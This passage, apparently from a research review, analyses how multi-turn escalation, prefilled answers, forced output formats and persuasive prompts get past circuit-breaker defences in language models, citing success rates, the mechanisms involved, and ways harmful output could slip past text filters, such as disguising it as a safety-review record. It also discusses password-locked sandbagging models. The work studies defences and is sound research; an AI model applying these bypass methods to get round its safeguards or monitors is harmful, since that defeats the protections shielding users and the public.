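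Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the scoring model's judgments of success didn't always match their own, so the 54.2% figure could be too high or too low. For the rest of the study, they carried out five attacks by hand, on five of the ten goals, and checked that each one met their criteria.

In the main experiment, the researchers took the final harmful answer from each of these conversations and fed it back to the model as input, varying how much of the conversation came before it. The shortest version included only the last request and the answer. Each longer version added one earlier exchange, until the whole conversation was included. Because the wording of the answer stayed the same, any change in the model's representations of it had to come from the preceding text.

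Such changes are normal because each layer of a language model adjusts a token's vector using the tokens before it. The question was whether the conversation history would move a harmful answer's vectors towards those of harmless text.

To measure this, the team trained activation probes. For the circuit-breaker model, they used the vectors from layer 20, one of the layers where Zou and colleagues had applied rerouting. They trained the probe to label 2,400 request-answer pairs from the circuit-breaker set as harmful and 2,400 from the retain set as harmless. On held-out tokens from these single-turn examples, the probe was right 99.9% of the time. A similar probe for ordinary Llama-3 reached 99.7%.

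The probe labels each token in an answer as harmful or not, and the result is the percentage labelled harmful. In the five conversations, this percentage tended to fall as the researchers restored more of the history. The steepest drop usually came with the first additional exchange, though not in the firearm conversation. With the whole conversation in context, the answer's vectors were closer to the retain set than to the circuit-breaker set. Ordinary Llama-3 showed the same trend, so circuit-breaker training had not created the effect.

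This would explain why the breaker fails. Rerouting is supposed to leave the model's representations of retain-set text unchanged, so if a conversation leads the model to represent a harmful answer in much the same way, the model isn't trained to disrupt that answer. Each message keeps the model's representations close to those of harmless text, while the conversation builds up the context the model needs for a harmful answer.

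The probe's high accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because circuit-breaker training had already pushed the two sets apart at the layers the probe used, making them easy to distinguish. The team also seems to have split tokens at random between training and testing, which would put tokens from the same answer in both sets. The probe's behavior on long conversations, which it never saw in training, is much less certain. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may be detecting some other difference between conversations and single-turn examples rather than the model's representation of harm.

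The five conversations were all successful attacks. If the history disables the breaker, the probe should classify more of the answer's tokens as harmful in failed attacks, but the study did not examine any. It also didn't put an unrelated harmless conversation before the answer to test whether any long history has the same effect, or move the vectors directly to see whether the breaker would then activate. The link between the probe's classifications and the breaker's failure is therefore a plausible inference.

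### Does it matter that there are several turns?

Several additional tests narrowed down which part of the conversation history matters. In one, Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation, except the final answer, into a single user message, so the model had no reason to treat the earlier replies as its own. The probe's results were almost identical to those for the normal conversation. The circuit-breaker model still gave harmful answers to four of the five combined messages, refusing only the firearm one.

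This suggests that the content of the conversation matters more than its division into turns. The failure is also harder to dismiss, because Zou and colleagues limited their claim to one request and one answer, and a combined message is a single request, though an unusually long one. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker would rarely work this way, because someone has to write the model's side of the conversation first.

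However, other models may be more sensitive to the division into turns. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that the same prompt content could have different outcomes when sent in one turn or over several, and that protection against one form did not guarantee protection against the other. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns the representations of five answers in two closely related 8B models, while the second is about whether larger commercial models complied with a different kind of attack.

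In a second control, the team hid the model's earlier replies so that they could no longer affect the vectors of the final answer. In some conversations, including the one about drug synthesis, the probe then labelled more of the answer harmful, so the model's own words had evidently helped make the answer seem harmless. In others, hiding the replies made little difference, so the effect probably came mostly from the user's messages.

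Replacing the whole history with an explicit statement of the harmful goal gave the clearest result, consistently producing a large increase in the share of tokens that the probe labelled harmful. When the user states a harmful intent openly, it seems to affect how the model represents everything that follows, and escalation works by never stating that intent.

### What stays the same for a text classifier

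An output classifier that reads only the final answer receives the same input in all of these conditions, so it must give the same result. The conversation history can't affect that result by changing the protected model's activations, because the classifier doesn't use them. An activation probe does, and adding more conversation before an unchanged answer caused the probe in this experiment to label less and less of the answer as harmful.

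A classifier that reads the whole conversation falls somewhere between the two. It doesn't share the protected model's activations, but it is usually a language model too, so its representation of the answer also depends on the earlier turns. A gradual build-up might make the classifier more likely to judge the answer harmless, or it might equally make the attack easier to recognise, since the earlier questions could show where the conversation was heading. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not run any text classifiers, so we can't tell from their experiment which effect to expect.

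The experiment also held the answer's wording fixed, whereas in a real attack the conversation affects which words the model chooses. In one of the five attacks, the questions were about wartime history, and the final answer read as an account of what soldiers had done. It met the team's criteria for a harmful answer, but a classifier might rate it as milder than a manual written in response to a blunt request. So a classifier that reads only text avoids one way of being misled, but the answer's wording could still mislead it. Results for other models suggest that this second problem is real. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded 40% to 48% of the time on average with any of three text-based guard models in place.

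### Retraining circuit breakers on multi-turn attacks

If the original training missed the internal states that conversations lead to, it makes sense to add examples from conversations. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *X-Boundary* with their own circuit-breaker versions of several models, which they tested against three multi-turn attacks, Crescendo, ActorAttack and RedQueen. ActorAttack approaches the attacker's goal through people and things connected with it, and RedQueen presents the request as an attempt to prevent harm.

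The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column is the share of harmless requests that the model refused on XSTest, a hand-written set of questions that sound more dangerous than they are.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 36.5% | 5.0% | 18.0% | 12.0% |
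| Circuit breakers, multi-turn data added | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 23.6% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 8.4% |

In the test by Lu and colleagues, circuit breakers trained on single-turn data cut Crescendo's success rate by almost half, from 34% to 18%. In the experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the same attack's success rate fell by only about a sixth, from 64.2% to 54.2%. The experiments differed in many ways, including the harmful goals, the model that wrote the attacks and the layers where training applied rerouting. The attack was also weaker in the test by Lu and colleagues, since it succeeded only 34% of the time against the undefended model. Circuit breakers probably give some protection against a mediocre multi-turn attacker and less against a good one.

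Adding multi-turn data further improved the defence against all three attacks. The training conversations came from ActorAttack, so the drop from 36.5% to 16.5% on that attack partly comes from training on similar material. None of the training data came from RedQueen or Crescendo, so the improvement on those is better evidence that the defence generalises, but that evidence rests on few cases. The Crescendo results are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 goals, so the fall from 18% to 10% would be about four goals.

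To build the retraining data, Lu and colleagues used ActorAttack conversations to get harmful answers from DeepSeek's chat model, and kept the answers that the HarmBench classifier judged harmful. For circuit breakers, they paired each answer with the corresponding single-turn request and left out the conversation. The defended model learned to disrupt the kind of answer that a multi-turn attack produces, without seeing the history that leads to it. The retraining still helped a lot, which suggests that part of the original weakness came from the wording and style of the answers, and not only from the effect of conversation history on identical words. Lu and colleagues did not test training on whole conversations, which might help more.

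Adding the multi-turn data also sharply increased unnecessary refusals, from 12.0% to 23.6% on XSTest and from 26% to 52% on PHTest. Both test sets contain harmless requests that look suspicious. A model that refuses half of such requests will also refuse many attacks without recognising them, so its low attack success rate is less impressive. Answers to multi-turn attacks are often close to legitimate answers on the same subject, and rerouting the harmful answers tends to disturb the legitimate ones.

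X-Boundary, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, keeps the rerouting and retain losses and adds a third:

L_sep = ReLU(cosine similarity(r_refusal, r_borderline))

Here r_refusal is the retrained model's vector for a refusal, and r_borderline is the original model's vector for a borderline exchange, meaning a harmless one on a sensitive subject. The loss falls to zero when the two vectors are at right angles. The loss uses refusals because the retain set contains them and most of the rerouted harmful vectors end up near them. Pushing refusal vectors away from borderline ones therefore pushes the harmful vectors away too. The training also adds as many as 500 borderline exchanges to the retain set.

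On Llama-3, this gave almost the same resistance to attack as circuit breakers with multi-turn data, while refusals on XSTest fell back to 8.4%, close to the original model's 6.8%. Refusals on PHTest were 28.7%, still about twice the original model's rate. On OR-Bench, the excessive-refusal benchmark also used in the *AnchorRep* tests, refusals fell from 36% to 8%. However, the added harmless exchanges came from the same source as OR-Bench, so the hand-written XSTest is a fairer measure.

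Circuit breakers worked badly on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On a version of Llama-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason, adding circuit breakers with multi-turn data only reduced the success rate of ActorAttack from 83.5% to 77.5%, while X-Boundary reduced it to 34%. But circuit breakers also barely reduced the success rate of single-turn HarmBench requests, from 55.4% to 52.8%. The training seems to have had little effect on this model in general, so the result is weak evidence about conversations in particular. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may organise their representations differently.

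A year later, *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, independently tested X-Boundary on Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks succeeded on the first attempt 18.1% of the time with the defence and 62.1% without it. Lu and colleagues had found similar rates on the older Llama-3. *MultiBreak* still concludes that current defences don't fully prevent multi-turn jailbreaks.

A benchmark may overstate how well a defence works if its attacks don't react to the defended model's replies. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn research by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes static tests, which fix the conversation in advance, from interactive tests, in which each new message depends on the model's last reply. Another defence, a filter that tracks how risk develops over a dialogue, had very different results in two tests. In *MultiBreak*, it reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4.1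 mini from 71.0% to 19.4%. When Gong and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o with five attacks that refined their messages in response to feedback, the average success rate fell only from 58.3% to 50.2%. The two tests used different models, so the feedback may not explain the whole gap. But no published experiment appears to have repeated the Scale AI test on a retrained model, so X-Boundary has yet to be tested against the kind of attacker that did best against the original circuit breakers.

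Other researchers have tried to train resistance to multi-turn attacks without rerouting, by showing models examples of attack conversations or by rewarding safer replies within them. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) argues that these methods can't precisely identify which turns are dangerous, so they may miss risk that builds up early in a conversation or make the model so cautious that it becomes less helpful. The second problem resembles the one Lu and colleagues found with retrained circuit breakers.

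Many automated multi-turn attacks use a judge to score each reply and decide what to ask next. *D-Judge*, by Gong and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged but rewrites its replies so that they keep their meaning and seem more harmful to that judge, which misleads the attacker about its progress. On GPT-4o, this reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 58.3% to 8.6%. Gong and colleagues report that combining *D-Judge* with circuit breakers worked better than either defence alone. *D-Judge* would probably do little against an attacker who had already worked out the conversation on another model.

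## Does prefilling the model's answer defeat circuit breakers?

In published tests, prefilling alone has rarely got past circuit breakers. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer so that it continues from them. It produced harmful answers for 0.2% to 5.4% of requests, the lowest rate of the three attacks that researchers have said break circuit breakers. Embedding-space attacks reached 100%, and multi-turn conversations more than 50%. An attack related to prefilling, which forces the answer into a chosen format, succeeded for 32% of requests alone and 78% when combined with a persuasive prompt. All of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

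### Why a few words defeat refusal training

If an answer already opens by agreeing to help, the most likely continuation is more help, no matter who wrote the opening. Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and in a prefilling attack the attacker supplies those tokens.

Prefilling sharply reduces refusals even in models from 2025. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) found that prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%, including on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 held out longer but refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn partway through the harmful answer, Claude again refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. Claude could still refuse,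 but it had learned to do so mainly at the start of an answer.

For a prefill attack to work, the opening words have to be placed in the model's answer itself. In *Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025), asking the model in the prompt to start with a particular phrase almost never worked, and prefilling irrelevant text worked far less well than prefilling a suitable opening.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) looked inside the model for the reason prefilling works. The model represented a request as harmful just as strongly when prefilling made it comply as when it refused. Compliance depended instead on attention, which lets each token's vector take in information from earlier tokens. Blocking attention from the early part of the continuation to the prefilled words raised refusals by 21 percentage points. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere did not have this effect. A base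 model depended on the prefilled words in the same way, so this dependence seems to be an ordinary feature of how models continue text.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the start of its answers. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested more than 20 ways to prefill answers and found that prefilling worked consistently against all the major open-weight models of the time. Some commercial services have also allowed prefilling, including Anthropic's in 2024, but closed models typically have external defences.

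### The original tests

Zou and colleagues prefilled each answer with a generic sentence agreeing to the request. The table compares the attack success rate with the rate for the same requests without an attack.

| Model | Plain request | Prefilled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 57.8% | 95.0% |
| Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | 16.5% | 46.9% |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 4.9% | 4.9% |
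| Llama-3-8B, original | 12.4% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 1.2% | 3.3% |

Prefilling made the original Llama-3 almost seven times as likely to comply. With circuit breakers, prefilling raised the compliance rate by about two percentage points on Llama-3 and not at all on Mistral. Adversarial training against a different attack gave much less protection. However, generic openings are a fairly weak form of prefilling, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an opening written for the specific request can work better.

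They also ran a similar test on models that operate software. These models act by writing function calls, which contain a tool's name and the details it needs, such as an email's recipient and text. Some services let a developer force the model to call a particular function, so its answer must begin with that function's name. The team wrote 100 harmful requests, in areas such as fraud and harassment, and used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. With forced calls, ordinary Llama-3 complied with 82% of the requests, or 78% with a safety prompt, while the rerouted version complied with 14%. The rerouted version's rate was therefore about 83% lower than ordinary Llama-3's and 82% lower than the rate with the safety prompt, although the paper's text gives these reductions as 84% and 83%.

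The rerouted model complied with 14% of requests when it was forced to make a function call, compared with 3.3% for prefilled conversation. But the requests were different, and the model complied with 8% of the function-calling requests even when nothing forced a call. Both training sets also included function-calling examples, so the result doesn't show that circuit breakers trained only on conversations would protect a model that uses tools.

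### Why the breaker reacts to a prefilled answer

A prefilled answer closely resembles the text that rerouting trains on. For Llama-3, that text was harmful answers with the requests removed. An attacker who prefills a harmful opening puts the same kind of text into the model's context.

The layer-by-layer analysis by Zou and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave the original and rerouted versions of Llama-3 a prefilled answer that began the first step of some harmful instructions, then compared the two models' vectors for each token. The vectors were similar at layer 5 but diverged sharply from layer 10, the first of the two layers where training had applied rerouting. This happened while the models were still reading the prefilled words, so the breaker had triggered before the rerouted model wrote anything of its own.

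An ordinary model continues a prefilled harmful answer because its new tokens attend to the prefilled ones. In a rerouted model, the vectors for the prefilled tokens no longer resemble the ones that would lead to a harmful continuation, which probably removes what makes prefilling work. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly, for example by restoring the original vectors for the prefilled tokens alone.

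The team plotted five cases across the two models, and in four of them the breaker triggered during the prefilled text. In the fifth, on Mistral, they had disguised a sensitive word in the prefill, and the breaker triggered only after the model had started writing. In that case the similarity between the vectors fell only slightly, though the vectors in later layers grew much longer. Recognisable harmful wording therefore seems to affect how soon the breaker triggers. Five chosen examples can't show how often it triggers late, and their prefills went further into the harmful answer than the generic ones in the scored test.

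### Later tests of prefilling

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, write that prefilling easily bypasses existing defences, including the best ones. Their own results contradict this for circuit breakers. They used 500 harmful requests from three benchmarks and compared several kinds of training, with these attack success rates:

| Model | Original | More refusal training | Refusal training with harmful openings | Circuit breakers |
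|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

More standard refusal training barely helped Llama-3 and made Llama-2 more vulnerable. Training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals worked about as well as circuit breakers, so resistance to ordinary prefilling doesn't require rerouting. A separate table in the paper gives the circuit-breaker versions of Llama-3 and Mistral identical scores on two capability tests, which looks like a copying error, so I would treat the paper's figures with some caution. But its low rates for prefilling agree with those of Zou and colleagues.

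Other defences have not always withstood prefilling. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a different training method against prefilled openings of 5 to 25 tokens. The method reduced the average success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but prefilling still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B. The researchers had designed the method for attacks through the prompt, and its failure on Llama-3-8B shows that such a defence doesn't necessarily stop prefilling.

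Stronger forms of prefilling might still work against circuit breakers. Struppek and colleagues found that some large reasoning models resisted generic openings but not ones tailored to the model. The length of the opening also matters. In tests by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to refuse partway through an answer did so only 47% to 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. Neither experiment shows how a rerouted model would respond. A long harmful opening might even make the breaker more likely to trigger, since it contains more of the text that rerouting disrupts. To supply such an opening, the attacker must also already have a good part of a harmful answer.

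### Forcing the answer into a format

Many services let developers require answers in a fixed format, such as a form with named fields, so that other software can read them. The service enforces the format through constrained decoding, which means that at each step it rules out every token that would break the format, and the model chooses among the rest. An attacker who controls the format can force chosen text into the answer and let the model continue from there. This resembles prefilling, but the format can also shape later parts of the answer and rule out a refusal that doesn't fit.

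Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, tested the forced format on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its public circuit-breaker version, using 50 AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested persuasive prompts from an automated attack, alone and combined with the forced format.

| Attack | Ordinary Llama-3 | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt alone | 82% | 6% |
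| Forced format alone | 84% | 32% |
| Forced format with a disguised request | 24% | 14% |
| Forced format and persuasive prompt | 94% | 78% |

With circuit breakers in place, the forced format alone succeeded on 16 of the 50 requests. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 46%, but even 21% is well above the rates for ordinary prefilling. This comparison across studies is loose because the requests and judges differed. The low success rate for disguised requests probably isn't due to the defence, because the model without circuit breakers also struggled to work out what the attacker was asking.

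The persuasive prompt and the format together succeeded on 39 requests. Alone, the prompt had succeeded on 3 and the format on 16, so at least 20 of the 39 had resisted both attacks separately. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the persuasive prompt keeps the harmful representation from forming, and the format then commits the model to a harmful answer. This would resemble the explanation for multi-turn attacks, where earlier text makes a harmful answer look more harmless to the model. But they did not measure the model's activations, so their explanation is a hypothesis.

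The format can also prevent the model from ending its answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe circuit breakers as training a model to stop, but representation rerouting doesn't work that way, since its loss doesn't favour ending the answer. The format still matters because a rerouted model normally either refuses or lapses into gibberish, and a strict format may prevent the refusal, so that a triggered breaker produces only gibberish.

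### What a text filter would see

Zou and colleagues used a text classifier to score their attacks, but none of these studies tested one as a filter on the outputs of circuit-breaker models, so any estimate of how well a filter would catch those outputs is an inference. The question matters mainly for commercial services, because anyone running their own copy of an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

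A prefilled opening often names the harmful task and agrees to it, which gives a filter clear evidence in the first line. In the closest available test, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues gave guard models a harmful request together with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Across four sets of requests, Llama Guard 4 flagged 91.0% to 94.9% of these pairs, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 95.6% to 99.6%. However, the answers came from a GPT model that the team had trained to comply, and a rerouted model's answer might be much less coherent after the opening.

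An explicit prefilled opening could also make a filter look more useful than it is. If the circuit breaker triggers and the model writes gibberish after the prefilled words, the filter may still flag the answer because of those words. This would raise the detection rate without stopping anything harmful. A service could avoid this problem by sending the filter only the words the model wrote, but it would lose the clearest evidence of a real attack.

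Prefilling doesn't require the attacker to disguise the request, so a filter that reads the user's message could catch the attack before the model answers. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* makes a similar argument for monitors that read the model's representation of the prompt. The prefilled words come after the prompt, so they can't change that representation.

Forced formats could make answers harder to filter by spreading them over short fields, because a filter that checks each field separately might find nothing harmful in any of them. But when the format contains explicit harmful text, the answer repeats it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on the formats themselves, and it flagged 97.7% of those with explicit harmful text, so it would probably also flag many answers containing the same words. It flagged only 1.7% of formats that disguised the request. The answers might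 still be easier to recognise than the formats, because the model has to write out the harmful content for the attacker to read it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that output filtering has a more basic limit. An attacker can make a harmful answer look like a record from a legitimate safety review, which quotes harmful questions and answers to assess them. A filter that reads only the output would have to either block real reviews or let the attack through. They give an example but don't measure how often such an answer would get past a classifier.

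## Are the outputs of a broken circuit breaker usable or degraded?

The outputs can be either. Some attacks keep the breaker from triggering, so the model writes a clear, usable answer. Others only delay it, and the model writes part of an answer before the text becomes incoherent. No published study appears to have sorted a large set of these outputs by quality, so nobody knows how common each result is. The best measurements come from models without circuit breakers, whose jailbroken answers range from nearly as good as their normal ones to fluent but wrong.

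### Four kinds of output

| Output | What a text classifier should do | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent and harmful | Block it | A miss gives the attacker everything they asked for |
| Harmful in tone but wrong or empty | Block it, since the classifier can't check the facts | A miss usually helps the attacker little, though following wrong instructions can also hurt people |
| Harmful at first, then incoherent | Block it because of the opening | A miss can cost almost as much as a complete answer if the important details came first |
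| Incoherent throughout | Block it or let it through | Either choice costs little |

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) similarly sorts outputs into harmful, partly harmful, refusing and confused, and counts partly harmful outputs as successful attacks. It has no separate label for text that starts coherently and then becomes incoherent. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers have not yet compared them with human judgments.

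Blocking gibberish does little harm, because even a user with a harmless request loses nothing useful. Suspending users over it would do more harm, because circuit-breaker models also answered many harmless requests with gibberish in the *AnchorRep* tests.

Missing a harmful output does more damage than flagging a harmless one, so a classifier that flags too much is better than one that flags too little. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) sent a small Qwen model 10,000 altered versions of each harmful request and labelled 500 of the outputs by hand, counting partial or degraded harmful content as harmful. Only 14% of the outputs that the Granite judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. But of the harmful outputs that at least one of them flagged, Granite caught 85% and HarmBench 30%. HarmBench would therefore be the better choice for measuring an attack, and Granite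 for blocking one. All the outputs were responses to harmful requests, however, so the experiment doesn't show how often Granite would block an ordinary user's answer.

Both judges may also have missed most of the harmful text. They passed about 3.8 million outputs, and 3 of the 96 that the researchers checked were harmful. If that share is typical, about 119,000 harmful outputs got past both judges, while the two together caught about 29,000. The estimate rests on three outputs, but even at 1%, the bottom of the study's confidence interval, the judges would have missed about 38,000. The Qwen model had no circuit breakers, but the result suggests that partial and degraded harmful content is easy to overlook.

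### Why a late trigger leaves part of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time and can't revise earlier tokens. If an attack makes the start of a harmful answer look harmless to the model, the circuit breaker doesn't trigger at first. It may trigger later, once the content becomes more recognisably harmful, but the earlier text stays intact.

Suppose the breaker had a 20% chance of triggering at each sentence. The model would complete the first five sentences 33% of the time and the first ten 11% of the time. In practice the chance probably changes as the answer becomes more specific. The attacker's gain also depends on the order in which the answer presents information, because the opening sentences might hold only general background or the one detail the attacker lacked. An attacker who can try repeatedly might also collect several useful fragments.

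Zou and colleagues described such late triggers as common but didn't report how often they happen or measure whether the surviving text was useful.

The closest figure to a rate of degraded outputs comes from Cygnet, a closed circuit-breaker model that prints a notice when its breaker triggers. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* attacked Cygnet with many altered versions of each request. Of the responses that a classifier marked as harmful, 90% contained the notice, so the breaker had triggered in most of these apparent successes.

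The classifier's 38% false-positive rate on Cygnet may mean that 38 of every 100 flagged responses were harmless. If so, even if all 38 contained the notice, at least 52 of the 62 real successes (84%) did too, so false positives alone probably don't explain the result. But the figure covers only responses marked as harmful, so it doesn't show how often the breaker stopped an answer in time.

By contrast, Li and colleagues' red teamers achieved most of their successes against Cygnet before the breaker had triggered. Late triggers seem common when an attack alters a direct request and less important when it uses a careful conversation, perhaps because the altered request still contains the harmful request, while the conversation can avoid stating it. For rerouting alone, the best evidence of late breakdown is the stuttering that Geisler and colleagues observed.

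### Measuring whether text is coherent

Perplexity is a common automatic measure of coherence. It shows how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4. Random strings of words have far higher perplexity.

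In their test of harmless requests, Zou and colleagues counted a circuit-breaker model's answer as a refusal if it contained refusal phrases or had high perplexity. The refusal rates they reported may therefore include some gibberish answers. They did not publish perplexity scores for outputs under attack.

Such scores could mislead anyway, because perplexity averages over the whole text. If an answer has 100 clear tokens at a perplexity of 5, followed by 300 tokens of gibberish at 2,000, its overall perplexity is about 450. That score suggests nonsense, even though the first quarter might be usable. Measuring each short stretch separately would show where the answer breaks down. Repetitive text can also be useless yet score low, because a model soon predicts each repeat easily. The repeated single letters from the first embedding-space attack would probably have had very low perplexity.

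Human ratings can separate qualities that perplexity mixes together. *Speak Easy* (2025) defines coherence as whether an answer is logically connected and consistent enough for a malicious user to follow, and actionability as whether it gives clear steps for carrying out the harmful act. The paper took ten harmful answers that had these two qualities and two others, used GPT-4 to write 16 versions of each with different combinations of the four, and had people rate how harmful each version was. An answer can have either quality without fully having the other, as with a smooth essay that gives no clear steps or a list of clear steps that breaks off. Nobody appears to have published such ratings for circuit-breaker models under attack.

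### Why multiple-choice scores can mislead

An experiment from August 2026 shows how much short and long answers can differ. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* studied models that other researchers had trained to answer test questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. One of these models also had circuit breakers, which disrupted its internal state whenever the password was missing.

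The team tried to recover the hidden knowledge without the password by setting part of the model's activations to the values they normally take when the password is present. They then measured how much of the lost accuracy this restored. For example, if accuracy were 70% with the password and 30% without it, recovering 89% of the loss would raise accuracy to about 66%.

On the circuit-breaker model, the method recovered 89% of the lost accuracy when measured by the probabilities of the answer letters, and 94% to 99% when the model generated its answer. But when the model wrote freely, its text was incoherent, scoring 0.45 for coherence compared with about 1.0 when the password was present. Counting only coherent answers, the recovery was 35%.

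The same method left the text fully coherent on models that had the password lock but no circuit breakers, so the damage came from the rerouting, not the changes to the activations. But the result is an average of only three runs. On a circuit-breaker model the team built itself, the method recovered nothing, even by the multiple-choice measure.

A multiple-choice answer needs only one good token, while useful instructions need hundreds in a row. If a model had a 99% chance of producing a good token at each step, it would have only a 5% chance of producing 300 in a row. A test that scores only the answer letter can therefore greatly overstate how useful the output is to an attacker. It can also understate the output's usefulness, because a model that writes two accurate paragraphs and then becomes incoherent before choosing a letter would score zero.

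The experiment is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because it changed activations inside the model while the breaker was still active, and the breaker kept disrupting them at every step. A jailbreak that keeps the breaker from triggering would avoid this disruption, so its output could be coherent throughout.

### Answers that sound harmful but don't help

A jailbreak can produce a poor answer even when no circuit breaker interferes. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. One published answer, which was cut short, seemed to begin dangerous instructions, but the full answers the team obtained were mostly vague or incoherent.

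They responded with a benchmark of 313 harmful requests and a scoring rule that gives credit for useful content:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A language model classifies the answer as a refusal or not, then rates how specific and how convincing it is on separate five-point scales, each converted to a range from 0 to 1. The score for a non-refusal is the average of the two converted ratings. For example, an answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for being convincing gets 0.75 and 0.25, for a score of 0.5. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

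The team compared several automatic scorers with human ratings of 1,361 responses. The table gives some of the results on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Scorer | Average difference from human ratings | Average error on responses that people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.372 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.761 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.239 |
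| StrongREJECT scoring rule | +0.012 | 0.196 |

Searching for refusal phrases badly overstated success, because any answer that didn't refuse got full credit. The moderation tool understated it, missing most of the harmful content. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) suggests that tools of this kind may struggle because a response can be toxic without answering the request, or give a harmful answer in neutral language.

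Souly and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks make models less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests, which they gave to a model that no longer refused them, and to harmless exam questions that GPT-4o would answer anyway, so only ability could affect the results. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower answer quality the most. But an attacker who chose the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on the StrongREJECT scale against each of three ordinary models.

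A convincing answer can still be wrong, and few people can check instructions for a weapon. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to sound dangerous, which triggered the model's own refusals. As a control, they reworded the same problems with unicorns and other harmless subjects.

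The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

tax = (accuracy before refusal training − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before refusal training

Accuracy after a jailbreak is measured only on questions that the model didn't refuse. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, reduced that accuracy by 91% in relative terms, to about 8%. Other attacks, including one that shows the model many examples of compliance, caused almost no loss of accuracy. On Claude, PAIR got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss from any attack was 26%. How often a jailbreak worked did not predict how much it reduced accuracy.

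Many of the wrong answers were fluent. In one example, a jailbroken model explained its calculation step by step, mishandled some pay rises and got 7 instead of 20. A text classifier would have no basis for treating this differently from a correct solution, since the subject and tone are the same. PAIR was also one of the most effective attacks in the StrongREJECT tests, where specific and convincing answers score higher. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that a high StrongREJECT score doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

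Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using multiple-choice questions mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. The team, which works at Anthropic, advises developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

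Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit from larger models. The choice of attacks may explain the difference, because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study hide the request in a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Still, losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning, and they averaged 40% in a preliminary test where the model had to carry out a task.

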